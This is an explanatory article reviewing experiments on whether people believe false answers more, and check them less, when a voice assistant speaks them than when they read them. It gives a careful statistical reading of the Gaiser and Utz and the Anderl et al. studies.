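# Spoken AI answers: whether voice makes falsehoods more believable and less often checked

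## How hearing an answer differs from reading it

A voice assistant is a computer system that answers questions in synthetic speech, through a smart speaker, phone, car or headset. For years people used voice assistants mainly to play music, set timers and switch off the lights. Now they also ask about symptoms, the news and what to do in an emergency, and some of the answers are false. Do people believe a false answer more readily when they hear it than when they read it, and do they check it less?

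More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), though that figure includes people who only dictate their questions. OpenAI hopes for more, and Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) describes its voice models as a step towards a future in which people mostly speak to AI.

Gaiser and Utz, in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, used the question of what to do on meeting a wolf as test material. Suppose a hiker asks this question and is told to make noise so that the wolf will not notice them. Making noise is sound advice because it lets the wolf know that a person is there. But the reason given is false, and anyone can see that without knowing about wolves, because noise makes a person easier to notice.

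When the answer is on a screen, the hiker can look back from "notice" to "noise" and spot the contradiction. If it sits on a page of search results, other results appear below it, each with the name of a website, and one of them may disagree. A speaker reads out the same words in a few seconds, and the hiker has to remember "noise" on hearing "notice" to catch the contradiction. The hiker sees no other results and may never learn where the advice came from. The hiker has to ask again to hear the answer again, and get out a phone to check it.

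### Three kinds of voice assistant

The oldest of the three designs is a smart speaker that reads out one search result. The system sends the question to a search engine, picks a passage and uses text-to-speech software to read it in a synthetic voice. A person or organisation usually wrote the passage, so a false answer tends to come from a false web page or a badly chosen extract. Gaiser and Utz point out that the listener cannot see the other results and depends on the search algorithm more than someone reading a list does.

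Another design puts a large language model, the kind of system behind a typed chatbot, between a model that transcribes the user's speech and one that converts the reply into sound. OpenAI calls this a cascaded system. Because the language model composes the answer itself, the answer may contain a falsehood that no website ever published. The original ChatGPT Voice used this design and was slow. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that it also ignored cues such as the speaker's tone and pacing.

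A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound without a separate text step in between. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked this way, but it had to wait for the user to stop talking and could start answering too early if the user paused to think. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, processes incoming sound while producing its own, so it can say "mhmm" while the user talks, and the user can interrupt it. It is only partly speech-to-speech, because it passes harder questions to a text model in the background and speaks the result.

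These differences matter to anyone who wants to check an answer. A cascaded system produces a written reply before converting it to speech. Uberti and Malkani describe how GPT-Live's server instead starts with continuous, sometimes overlapping speech, and uses partial transcripts and timing to determine who said what and divide it into messages. OpenAI warns users that the transcript may not exactly match the conversation, so a person who goes back to the text to look for a mistake may not find the exact sentence they heard.

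### What people use in December 2026

ChatGPT Voice shows the most text. It originally opened on a separate screen with an orb, but Engadget's *Now you can use ChatGPT Voice without leaving your chat* describes its move into the ordinary chat window, with a live transcript. The current default, Live, has run on an updated model since mid-October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), and its replies appear as text while the voice speaks them. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, mentions visual results but not links to sources, and advises users to check important information. Conversations can also continue while the phone is locked or through a car's display, and in those settings a transcript helps only users who read it later.

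Captions in Google's Gemini Live are off until the user turns them on, according to Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live*. Gemini Live provides a transcript when the chat ends. When 9to5Google's *Gemini Live now captions you, Search Live gets homescreen shortcut* covered the captions, they showed three lines at a time. Some Gemini responses have a button that opens a list of sources, but Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* says others have no links.

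Alexa+, the conversational version of Amazon's assistant, is now free to every Amazon Prime member, according to Hively (2026) in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. What a person sees depends on the device. The range that Amazon (2026) announced in October runs from the Echo Dot, a small speaker, to the Echo Show 16, which has a 16-inch display. A speaker with no screen cannot show a link or a caption, so listeners learn the source only if it is spoken aloud or they look for it afterwards. Customers can reread a spoken conversation later in a web browser, according to Amazon's *Continue Chats with Alexa+ on Your Browser*. Amazon advertises Reuters and the Associated Press among its news sources, which is reassuring in general but does not tell a listener where a particular sentence came from.

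### Three questions instead of one

It helps to split the question of whether people trust voice more into three: whether they believe a falsehood more when they hear it than when they read it, whether they find it harder to tell from a truth, and whether they check it less.

In most of this research, belief means message credibility, or how accurate and believable people rate a particular statement. This is separate from their opinion of the device, since someone may think poorly of Alexa and still believe what it said. Discernment is the ability to tell true from false, measured as the gap between the credibility people give true statements and false ones. Checking means consulting another source before accepting an answer. Researchers can measure it by asking people what they would do, asking what they usually do, or watching them, and these methods can give different results.

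The invented numbers below show how the answers can come apart. The ratings run from 1 (not credible) to 7 (fully credible).

| How people meet the answers | True answers | False answers | Discernment | False answers looked up, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a screen | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Aloud, in a voice that flatters everything | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Aloud, in a voice that is hard to follow | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3 |
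| Aloud, while driving | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

People who hear the flattering voice believe falsehoods more than readers do, but they distinguish true answers from false ones equally well. People who hear the hard-to-follow voice believe falsehoods no more than readers do, but they are half as good at telling true from false because they believe the true answers less. The drivers match the readers on both belief and discernment, but they don't look anything up. Researchers who measured only how much people believe false answers would find the problem with the flattering voice but miss the other two.

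The main concern is overreliance, which means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. None of the three measures captures it alone. A hiker who rates the wolf answer 4 out of 7 may still accept it because they have nothing better to go on, while another who rates it 6 may look it up out of habit.

### Reasons to expect that a voice misleads

The plainest reason an error is harder to catch in speech is that the words do not stay in view. Utz (2024), in *Before buying a voice assistant for Christmas, you should worry about misinformation*, gives the example of a text on appendicitis that lists the common symptoms and then states that about 80 per cent of people do not have the typical symptoms. A reader puzzled by the figure can look back at the previous line, but a listener has to remember it and compare the two statements while the voice continues.

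Readers slow down where something looks odd, often without deciding to, whereas a synthetic voice speaks doubtful claims at the same pace as safe ones. Listeners can interrupt, but they have to notice the problem first. ChatGPT users can also ask for slower speech, though they can't control the playback speed precisely.

People also tend to use voice when their hands or eyes are busy. Gaiser and Utz expect people to evaluate answers less critically while doing something else. Being busy seems even more likely to reduce checking, since a cook with dough on both hands may doubt an answer and still not look it up.

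The missing alternatives and missing sources aren't really properties of sound. A typed chatbot also gives one answer, and a speaking assistant could name its source in every reply or read out two conflicting answers. Gaiser and Utz cite a 2021 audit of Alexa by Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos in which the source of most responses was unknown, but that audit covered one product before it ran on language models. If an experiment finds a difference between a smart speaker and a full page of search results, the difference may have nothing to do with hearing.

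Finally, a voice can create social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being rather than a tool. Utz connects this feeling with a habit from ordinary conversation. When people ask somebody a question, they usually believe the reply and do not ask for its source, partly because asking would be rude and partly because most replies are true. The hypothesis is that people carry this habit over to a machine that talks, but not the suspicion they have learned to apply to websites. A well-timed "mhmm" could strengthen the effect. Schmitt, an information systems researcher whose work LSE describes, argues that a lifelike voice leads people to overestimate what the system can do, not only how sociable it is.

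Speech also has prosody, which includes pitch, pace, stress and pauses. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026) argues that misinformation in podcasts, radio and voice notes differs in structure from written misinformation, partly because prosody and emotion are persuasive in themselves. Human speakers sometimes reveal their doubts by hesitating, but a synthetic voice may deliver an invented fact as smoothly as a true one, so listeners may hear confidence that is unrelated to accuracy.

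### Sundar's MAIN model

Much of the research on spoken answers draws on *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008), a theory of how the technology that delivers a message affects its credibility, independently of its content. Sundar starts from the premise that people have too much information to weigh and so rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb. A capability of the technology supplies a cue, which triggers a heuristic, which leads to a judgement about quality and therefore credibility. This happens only if the person notices the cue, has the heuristic ready in mind, and finds it relevant. People can apply the heuristic deliberately, but more often they are unaware of it and would report only that the message seemed credible.

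The name comes from four groups of capabilities:

- Modality is the form in which information arrives, here speech or text. Speech may trigger a realism heuristic, by which people trust what resembles direct experience.
- Agency concerns who or what seems to be the source. A human-like voice may trigger the social presence heuristic.
- Interactivity covers what the user can do and how the system responds. A quick reply that takes up the user's last remark may give a sense of flow, as when two people hit it off.
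- Navigability is the means of moving through information, such as links, menus and ranked lists. A speaker without a screen has hardly any.

Sundar suggests that links in a text can make people stop and think about how one thing relates to another, and that browsing gives them a sense that they could verify what they read. A spoken answer without links loses both effects. Listeners might find it less credible because nothing about it looks verifiable, or they might have no prompt to doubt it.

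In general, Sundar's model offers many more reasons for possible effects than ways to choose between them. Speech might gain credibility from the realism heuristic, but Sundar also proposes an old-media heuristic, by which people trust text because they associate newspapers with stricter editing than broadcasting. A human-like voice creates social presence, but it might also weaken the machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine has no personal motives. Sundar expects the machine heuristic to help with objective matters such as selecting news, and social presence to help more with emotional ones. A warm voice could therefore make an assistant less credible when it gives facts about wolves. Almost any experimental result would fit some part of the model, so it cannot be used to predict whether speech or text will be believed more.

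### Reasons to expect the opposite

Processing fluency is how easy a message is to take in, and people seem to use that ease as a sign of truth. As the psychologist Norbert Schwarz says in USC Today, "Anything that makes you stumble, makes the information seem less true." A mispronounced name, a poor connection, an unfamiliar accent or the noise of a running tap can make speech hard to follow. If listening is harder than reading, people should be less likely to believe spoken answers, whether the answers are true or false.

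Listening is not necessarily harder than reading. Gaiser and Utz note that in teaching, a spoken explanation can take less mental effort than a written one, although following a lesson is quite different from judging whether an isolated fact is correct. When listening is harder, the difficulty can make an answer feel less true, but it can also use up the attention the listener needs to notice a contradiction. Both could happen to the same person with the same sentence, which is how the hard-to-follow voice in the table could lower trust in true answers while letting false ones go unnoticed.

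The balance may also shift as synthetic voices improve. A smoother voice is easier to follow, which should weaken the main reason to expect disbelief, and it sounds more like a person, which should increase social presence. If so, experiments with the flatter voices of older smart speakers would tend to understate the effect of current assistants.

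## The smart speaker experiments: identical answers read and heard

Gaiser and Utz tested belief fairly directly by giving people the same answers either in writing or aloud and asking how credible each one was. The first experiment had 399 participants in Germany, and the second had another 398. The *Journal of Media Psychology* published both in 2024. Gaiser and Utz knew of no earlier study that had compared spoken and text-based search in this way.

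The researchers preregistered both experiments, filing their analysis plan in advance so that they could not later switch unnoticed to one that made the results look better. Earlier research on sound and credibility had produced conflicting results, so they treated the effect of voice as an open question in the first experiment. They based their predictions for the second experiment on the results of the first, and one of those predictions failed in a way that is relevant here.

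### Six questions and one invented product

Gaiser and Utz recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The average age was 30 in the first experiment and 28 in the second, and about six in ten participants were men. Gaiser and Utz randomly assigned them to two groups. They told one group that it would see results from a new search engine called Yoursearch, and told the other that Yoursearch was a new smart speaker.

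Each participant got answers to six questions, two from each of three categories: health (how dangerous are e-cigarettes?), general facts (how many bones does a human body have?) and what to do in a particular situation, such as meeting a wolf. In each category, one answer was accurate and the other contained false information. For example, the advice on stopping a nosebleed was correct, but the advice on meeting a wolf wrongly told people to feed it.

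The search engine group read each answer as a snippet, the short extract shown under a link in search results. The smart speaker group played a recording of the same words in Alexa's voice. Gaiser and Utz made the recordings with an Amazon tool for creating Alexa content. Readers saw only one snippet per question, so competing search results cannot explain a difference between the groups.

For each participant, Gaiser and Utz also randomly assigned every answer a reputable source (an official authority or a public broadcaster), a poor one (a commercial website, a lifestyle magazine or a question-and-answer portal) or none. Participants noticed the difference. In the first experiment, they rated the reputable sources 5.23 out of 7 for credibility and the poor ones 3.20.

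After each answer, people rated how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described the information, from 1 (very badly) to 7 (very well). The average of the three ratings was the message credibility score. People also rated how relevant the topic was to them and whether they could have answered the question beforehand. The groups were almost equal on the latter rating, so the listeners did not simply know less.

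### Listeners believed the false answers more

| | Read | Heard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all answers | 5.44 | 5.66 | 0.22 |
| True answers (from the statistical model) | 5.73 | 5.85 | 0.12 |
| False answers | 5.16 | 5.48 | 0.32 |
| Second experiment, all answers | 5.54 | 5.75 | 0.21 |
| True answers | 5.84 | 5.94 | 0.10 |
| False answers | 5.24 | 5.56 | 0.32 |

In both experiments, listeners rated the answers about a fifth of a point more credible than readers did, mostly because they rated the false answers higher. Hearing a false answer instead of reading it added about a third of a point, while hearing a true one added about a tenth, too little to distinguish from chance in either experiment. As a result, listeners' ratings of false answers were closer to readers' ratings of true answers than to readers' ratings of the same false answers.

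Neither group was very sceptical. Even people who read the false answers rated them above 5 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. The difference between the groups was a third of a point, which does not really justify Utz's statement in *Hearing or Reading*, a short summary for the University of Tübingen, that people regard false information as "far more credible" when an assistant reads it out.

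Gaiser and Utz also asked participants to rate the product as a whole. In the first experiment, the supposed smart speaker scored 5.21 and the supposed search engine 4.89. In the second, the scores were 5.02 and 4.84, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant (p = .06). The extra belief in the answers appeared in both experiments, but the better opinion of the device is less certain.

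These results count against the idea that speech loses credibility because it is harder to take in, at least when people listen to a clear recording without doing anything else.

### Working out discernment

Discernment, the gap between the ratings of true and false answers, takes a little arithmetic. The statistical model for the first experiment starts from a true answer on a screen, which gets 5.73, and then adds or subtracts something for each change:

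- Making the answer false takes off 0.57.
- Speaking it adds 0.12.
- An answer that is both false and spoken gets another 0.21. Statisticians call this an interaction, because it appears only when the two changes occur together.

A false answer on a screen therefore scores 5.73 − 0.57 = 5.16. A true spoken answer scores 5.73 + 0.12 = 5.85. A false spoken answer scores 5.73 + 0.12 − 0.57 + 0.21 = 5.49, which is 0.01 away from the average that Gaiser and Utz report. Discernment, the gap between the scores for true and false answers, is 0.57 for readers and 0.57 − 0.21 = 0.36 for listeners.

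Subtracting the article's averages doesn't give a reliable measure of discernment in the first experiment. The article prints the same average for true answers in both groups, 5.79, with the same standard deviation, and that can't be right for both. Half of the answers were true, so each group's overall average should lie midway between its averages for true and false answers. With 5.79, the overall averages would be about 5.48 for readers and 5.64 for listeners, but Gaiser and Utz report 5.44 and 5.66. The model's figures match both reported averages to within about a hundredth. The same 5.79 also appears for spoken answers without a source, so it may be a copying slip. Using it would give a discernment of 0.63 for readers and 0.31 for listeners, making speech look worse than it was.

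In the second experiment, the printed averages are consistent with each other. Readers' discernment was 5.84 − 5.24 = 0.60 and listeners' was 5.94 − 5.56 = 0.38. The model table for that experiment gives smaller figures, 0.50 and 0.31, and lists 399 participants where the text has 398. By either set of figures, listeners' discernment was a little under two thirds of readers'.

The size of the loss is much less certain than its existence. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the interaction runs from 0.05 to 0.36 in the first experiment and from 0.04 to 0.34 in the second. Listeners would tell true from false almost as well as readers at the low end of these intervals, and less than half as well at the high end.

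The upper limit of the rating scale could also explain some of this pattern, if voice makes every answer sound a bit better. True answers already scored close to 6 out of 7, so voice had less room to raise their scores than those of false answers.

Alternatively, fewer listeners may have noticed the errors, and the spread of the ratings fits this explanation reasonably well. In the second experiment, the standard deviation of readers' ratings was 1.00 for true answers and 1.52 for false ones, which is what we would expect if most readers missed the errors and a minority caught them and rated the answers much lower. Among listeners it rose less, from 1.03 to 1.29. If everyone who caught an error rated the answer 3, and everyone else rated it as though it were true, the averages would mean that about 21% of readers and 13% of listeners caught the error. The 3 is invented, so these shares are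 only an illustration, but Gaiser and Utz have made their data public, so anyone could check the actual distribution.

Utz attributes the results to social presence and to listeners' inability to reread. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments measured neither, nor did they measure how much mental effort people made. Gaiser and Utz leave the underlying processes to later research.

### When nobody names the source

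The result about sources is probably the most useful one for anybody who designs a voice assistant, and it is also the one that people are most likely to overstate. These are the average ratings, with true and false answers taken together:

| Source given | Read, first experiment | Heard, first experiment | Read, second experiment | Heard, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable | 5.65 | 5.80 | 5.60 | 5.81 |
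| None | 5.37 | 5.79 | 5.58 | 5.91 |
| Poor | 5.30 | 5.40 | not given | not given |

In the first experiment, readers rated an answer without a source almost as low as one from a poor source. Listeners did not seem to mind a missing source, and rated such an answer as highly as one from a reputable source. But a poor source still lowered their ratings by 0.40 points, slightly more than it lowered readers' ratings.

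Anyone using a poor source for a spoken answer has a reason not to name it. Spoken answers credited to a source like a lifestyle magazine scored 5.40, while those with no credit scored 5.79. Leaving out the name raised the score by 0.39 points, more than the 0.22 gained by using a voice instead of text.

The second experiment confirmed only part of this. Listeners again rated unsourced answers at least as highly as those from reputable sources, and higher than readers did. But this time readers also rated unsourced answers about as highly as those from reputable sources (5.58 against 5.60). The results did not support Gaiser and Utz's prediction that the effect of the source would again differ between speech and text (p = .17). A difference at least this large would turn up about one time in six if there were no real difference.

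One line in the model table points the other way, giving unsourced spoken answers an extra 0.28 points (p = .006). That line compares only reputable sources with none, while the overall test covers all three source conditions. The table also implies that readers took off 0.19 points for a missing source, but the reported averages differ by only 0.02. It is not clear how to reconcile these figures, and Gaiser and Utz rely on the overall test.

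So there is decent evidence that listeners do not trust an answer less when it lacks a source, but not decent evidence that readers do. In her later article for a general audience, Utz presents readers' distrust of unsourced answers as a result of both experiments, although it appeared clearly only in the first.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people trusted a typed chatbot's answers significantly more when they came with citations, which fits the first experiment's readers better. That study used a different kind of system, asked a different question (how much do you trust this answer?) and did not involve speech, so it cannot settle which of the two German experiments was atypical.

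The listeners' indifference matters because Alexa users at the time got none of the rankings, brand names and dates that help people judge results on a screen. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*, compared Alexa to Google's "I'm feeling lucky" button, which takes people straight to the first result. Gaiser and Utz suggest that smart speakers should always name the source, offer several answers, or warn the listener that other answers disagree before reading one out. Their data best support naming the source, because listeners did take a poor source into account once they heard its name.

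### Caring about the topic did not help

According to the elaboration likelihood model, a well-known theory of persuasion, people who care about a topic weigh the content of a message, while others rely on shortcuts such as the reputation of the source. Gaiser and Utz therefore expected errors to lower credibility most among people who found the topic relevant.

The prediction about shortcuts held in the first experiment, where the source mattered more to people with little interest in the topic. Contrary to the prediction about errors, people who found the topic less relevant distinguished more between true and false answers. Gaiser and Utz suggest that uninterested people may have spent more time on unfamiliar material because they wanted to do well in a study, and that interested people may have skimmed because they thought they already knew the answer.

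Another possible reason is the order of the questions. People rated the relevance of the information after hearing or reading it, with statements such as "The information was very relevant for my own life". Someone who has just noticed that an answer is nonsense is unlikely to call it relevant. Catching an error would then lower both ratings, making it look as though uninterested people were better at catching errors. Measuring interest before presenting the answers would have avoided this.

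In the first experiment, missing sources also mattered least to listeners when they cared little about the topic. Gaiser and Utz predicted the same result for the second experiment but did not find it (p = .69).

### What a quarter of a standard deviation means

Gaiser and Utz report an advantage for voice of d = 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the scores. For false answers alone, d was 0.24 and 0.23. They describe some of their effects as rather small, which is fair.

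If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen listener will rate a false answer higher than a randomly chosen reader will about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if voice had no effect. If people act on an answer only when their belief in it passes some threshold, a shift of this size would move at most nine or ten more people in a hundred past that threshold, and fewer if it were very high or very low.

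A single person's rating does not show whether that person listened to the answer or read it. But when an assistant answers millions of questions a day, a few extra people in every hundred who accept a false answer add up to a lot of people. This calculation assumes that a higher rating leads to action, which the experiments did not test.

### Where the design leaves room for doubt

The biggest problem is that, besides hearing or reading the answers, one group believed it was using a smart speaker and the other a search engine. People have spent years learning to be wary of search results, with their advertisements and dubious websites, and may not have learned the same about speakers. The label alone could therefore have produced part of the difference. To separate the effect of the label from that of the voice, an experiment would need a search engine that reads its result aloud, or a smart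 speaker that shows its answer on a screen. Utz's group later compared branded and unbranded agents to find out whether voice or conversation makes the difference. Some participants also knew Alexa's voice, and their opinion of Alexa may have influenced their responses.

Participants played a recording of an answer to a question someone else had chosen, rather than talking to a device. Unlike many real users, they had nothing else to do while listening. The rating task probably made them more careful too, since people are rarely asked to judge the accuracy of an answer they hear at home. On the other hand, someone who actually has a nosebleed has a better reason to pay attention than a paid participant.

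The experiments also used only six answers, three of them false. The statistical models account for some participants giving higher ratings than others, but not for differences between the questions. Because the second experiment used the same material as the first, it shows that the result holds for new participants, but not whether it would hold for new falsehoods. American researchers later reused some of the material to study accents, but all their participants listened to the answers, so they could not repeat the comparison with text.

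The experiments also used older technology. The journal received the manuscript in May 2022, so the voice is at least that old. The answers were short search extracts, not replies from a language model that can take a follow-up question. Participants were mostly young adults comfortable enough online to do studies for money. Children, blind people and older adults, who according to Utz find voice assistants especially convenient, might respond differently.

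Finally, Gaiser and Utz collected ratings but did not measure what people did next. Participants did not have to act on an answer, for example by deciding whether to feed a wolf, and nobody recorded whether they wanted to look anything up. IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a news item from the Tübingen institute about Gaiser's doctoral thesis, says that smart speaker users rarely question the answers they get, but a credibility rating cannot show whether they do.

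## Alexa, ChatGPT and Wikipedia compared: voice or conversation?

Gaiser and Utz's listeners heard the answers from a device that people talk to, so either the voice or the conversational format could explain why they believed more. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two by adding a typed chatbot to the comparison in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. The team, which included Utz, ran two preregistered experiments with adults in the UK, 556 in June 2023 and 666 that October. The participants were in their early forties on average, more than ten years older than the Germans in the earlier experiments.

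### Why the chatbot matters

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to Wikipedia, ChatGPT or Alexa, and all three gave the same answers. The Wikipedia group saw screenshots of real pages whose code the researchers had edited to insert their own text. The ChatGPT group watched screen recordings of somebody asking ChatGPT questions and ChatGPT typing the replies. The Alexa group watched videos of somebody asking Alexa the same questions and Alexa answering aloud.

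ChatGPT's reply is written, like a Wikipedia article, but it also answers someone's question, like Alexa's. If people miss errors because they hear the answer instead of reading it, those who watch ChatGPT type should catch errors about as well as Wikipedia readers. If people miss errors because they are less critical of something that answers them, they should do about as badly as Alexa listeners. People tend to believe replies in ordinary conversation, which is a reason to expect the second result if that habit extends to typed replies.

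The comparison doesn't fully separate voice from conversation. Chatbot text, like speech, arrives at a pace the user doesn't set, while an encyclopedia page appears all at once, so some of what looks like an effect of conversation could be an effect of pacing.

### Two to four errors in every false answer

The six questions asked what to do if you meet a wolf, what the risks of hookah smoking are, how many people died on the Titanic, what appendicitis is, how many bones the human body has, and what there is to know about Slovenia. For each question, the researchers wrote an accurate answer based on Wikipedia and other trustworthy sources, then a false version of it with two to four errors.

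Half the participants got the false versions for appendicitis, bones and the wolf, and the accurate versions for the rest. The other half got the reverse. Using both versions of each topic improves on Gaiser and Utz's experiments, in which the true and false answers were about different questions. A true answer there might have scored higher just because its topic was more familiar.

Some errors were factual and others were contradictions within the answer. The advice to make noise so that the wolf will not notice you comes from these experiments. Anderl and colleagues included contradictions so that catching an error would not depend entirely on what people already knew. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so the ratings do not show which errors they noticed.

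On the page after the answer, they rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable it was. By then the readers could no longer see the text either. The researchers describe the scale as having seven points in one place and five in another, so it isn't safe to compare their averages with Gaiser and Utz's.

The researchers dropped two topics for the second experiment. People had found the wolf answer less credible than the others, and those who got the bones answer from Alexa or ChatGPT had rated the false version slightly higher than the true one. Dropping these topics probably made it harder to show that the two conversational agents did worse, because the bones question had counted against them. The choice is therefore less suspicious than dropping questions after seeing the results usually is.

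### Discernment in each pair

Participants believed the voice assistant more than the encyclopedia in both experiments. They believed it more than the chatbot in the first experiment, but not significantly more in the second. The overall effect of presentation on belief also shrank, with partial eta squared (the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for) falling from 0.11 to 0.03.

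The results for discernment were less tidy:

| Comparison | What differs | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice and encyclopedia | Hearing and conversation | Voice worse (p < .001) | Voice worse (p = .008) |
| Voice and chatbot | Hearing | Voice worse (p = .02) | No significant difference (p = .67) |
| Chatbot and encyclopedia | Conversation | No significant difference (p = .21) | Chatbot worse (p = .03) |

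The comparison between voice and Wikipedia is the most solid and is consistent with Gaiser and Utz, but it is the least useful for identifying the cause. Taken alone, the first experiment suggests that the problem is hearing the answer, while the second suggests that it is conversation.

Anderl and colleagues write in their abstract that people detected errors better in static text than with either conversational agent, but for the chatbot, only the second experiment clearly supports this. They explain the results by suggesting that both voice and conversation have an effect. A typed chatbot can be read, which helps people detect errors, but it is also conversational, which makes detection harder, so it would fall somewhere between the encyclopedia and Alexa. That fits both experiments reasonably well. If the chatbot does belong in the middle, chance alone could easily push its results towards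 the encyclopedia's in one sample and towards Alexa's in the next.

A small sample is a poor explanation for why the second experiment did not find a difference in belief between voice and chatbot. The first experiment found a difference of d = 0.31, and the researchers made the second large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting one of d = 0.24. But they based this calculation on belief. Differences in discernment are harder to detect because they are differences between differences. The result for discernment (p = .67) is therefore weaker evidence that hearing an answer has no effect on telling true from false.

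### Taking off the logos

Participants may have been reacting to Alexa, ChatGPT and Wikipedia as brands. ChatGPT was about seven months old at the time of the first experiment and constantly in the news. So about half the participants in the second experiment got generic versions without the names or logos.

Branding had no detectable effect on how credible people found the answers (p = .97), or on how much presentation affected belief (p = .91) or discernment (p = .86). This removes one doubt about the German experiments, where participants may have recognised Alexa's voice and trusted Amazon.

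The broader doubt about labels remains, because people who saw an unbranded encyclopedia still knew it was an encyclopedia. An experiment could test this by showing a chatbot's whole reply at once, or by showing an encyclopedia's text gradually, as if it were being typed.

### Social presence and ease pull in opposite directions

After the last answer, participants rated how they had experienced the whole set. The ratings covered social presence, processing fluency (called ease of understanding below), enjoyment and mental effort. These are the averages for the first three, on scales from 1 to 7:

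| | Social presence, first / second experiment | Ease of understanding, first / second | Enjoyment, first / second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | 3.41 / 3.26 | 5.61 / 5.45 | 4.60 / 4.32 |
| Chatbot | 3.72 / 3.53 | 5.95 / 5.77 | 4.96 / 4.99 |
| Encyclopedia | 2.49 / 2.56 | 5.97 / 5.90 | 5.24 / 4.53 |

Alexa and ChatGPT both produced more social presence than Wikipedia, by roughly a point. Alexa scored slightly lower than ChatGPT, though not significantly so. This doesn't fit well with the idea that voice is special because it feels like a person. Typed conversation seems to be enough to create that feeling, at least when people are watching somebody else's conversation.

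Listeners found the answers harder to follow than readers did, as predicted. The researchers had also expected people to enjoy the agents more than Wikipedia, but Alexa scored lowest in both experiments, perhaps because watching a video of a stranger talking to a smart speaker is not very enjoyable.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which looks for a route from a cause to an effect through something in between. Take social presence. The analysis estimates how much more presence people felt with the agents than with the encyclopedia, and how much higher credibility was for each extra point of presence, with the other feelings held constant. Multiplying these two numbers gives the indirect effect through presence. The same calculation works for ease and enjoyment. Whatever part of the total difference in credibility these routes do not account for is the direct effect:

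total effect = direct effect + the sum of the indirect effects

People who felt more presence rated the answers as more credible, as did people who found the answers easier to understand. The agents scored higher on presence but lower on ease, so the two effects worked in opposite directions. In the first experiment, the agents together scored 1.08 points higher than the encyclopedia on presence and 0.19 points lower on ease. To use invented figures, if a point of presence added 0.1 to credibility and a point of ease added 0.5, greater presence would raise the agents' credibility by 0.11 and lower ease would reduce it by about 0.10, so the two effects would nearly cancel out.

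Including these feelings in the analysis did not much reduce the direct effect, and Anderl and colleagues suggest this may be because the feelings' effects cancel out. They take the analysis as support for their view that conversation threatens good judgement. That seems too generous a reading, because if the effects cancel out, they can't explain why the agents are more credible overall, and the advantage must come from something that nobody measured.

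Participants found ChatGPT easier to follow and more enjoyable than Alexa, and both qualities were associated with higher credibility. When the analysis controlled for these differences, Alexa's credibility advantage over ChatGPT grew, and in the second experiment it became statistically significant. Alexa's clumsier delivery may have hidden some of the voice's effect on belief. If so, a voice as easy and pleasant to take in as text would be more believable than the Alexa of 2023.

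Mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had expected readers to think harder about the answers because they could go back over them. The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence against the rereading explanation, since people may reread a line without remembering it as effort.

### Why the mediation analysis cannot establish causes

The researchers randomly assigned people to Alexa or Wikipedia, so differences between those groups are due to the presentation. Social presence was not randomly assigned, so its link with credibility is only a correlation between two sets of answers from the same people. Feeling that an intelligent being is there may make people believe it. People who believe the answers may conclude that the thing giving them is intelligent. Or some people may give high ratings to everything.

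Participants rated their feelings after they had rated all the answers, which makes it harder to dismiss the reverse explanation, that credibility shaped the feelings. They also rated those feelings only once, for true and false answers together, and the analysis tested whether feelings predicted credibility, not how well participants told true answers from false ones. Even if the feelings did raise credibility, that would explain why people believe an agent more, but not why they miss its errors.

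Anderl and colleagues acknowledge the causal problem and propose experiments to address it. Researchers could make the text harder to read to isolate the effect of ease. They could also make a voice sound more mechanical, or remind encyclopedia readers that people wrote the text.

### Trusting the encyclopedia and believing the chatbot

At the end, participants also rated how trustworthy they found each kind of source in general. In both experiments, they rated the encyclopedia highest, and their ratings for voice assistants and chatbots did not differ significantly. Yet they had found individual statements less credible when the statements came from the encyclopedia.

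This can happen because people judge Wikipedia in general by its reputation but judge a sentence on appendicitis by what it says. They can believe that chatbots make things up without applying that belief to the reply in front of them. A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" may therefore do little, since people already believe it. Surveys about trust in AI may also be a poor guide to whether people accept its answers.

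General distrust may be fading too. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne surveyed 173 Americans for *Personality over Precision* (2025). Those who used both ChatGPT and Google every day rated ChatGPT 4.30 out of 5 for trustworthiness and Google 4.17. Daily Google users who used ChatGPT less often rated ChatGPT 3.47 and Google 4.00. People who distrust ChatGPT presumably don't use it every day, so the survey can't show that use creates trust. But for ChatGPT's heaviest users, there may no longer be a gap between what they think of it and how they treat its answers.

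### Polished text has a similar effect without a voice

The wording was identical in all three conditions, so the chatbot in these experiments was conversational only in how it presented its answers. Real chatbots also write differently from encyclopedias, in fluent and often friendly prose that answers the exact question.

Eloquence alone can apparently make up for wrong answers. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that users rated an eloquent system with wrong answers as highly as a curt one with right answers. Eloquence describes the language and processing fluency describes the reader's experience, but the two are probably related, because well-written sentences are usually easier to take in. The systems differed in both style and accuracy, and the equal ratings could mean either that users noticed some of the errors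 and forgave them or that they noticed none.

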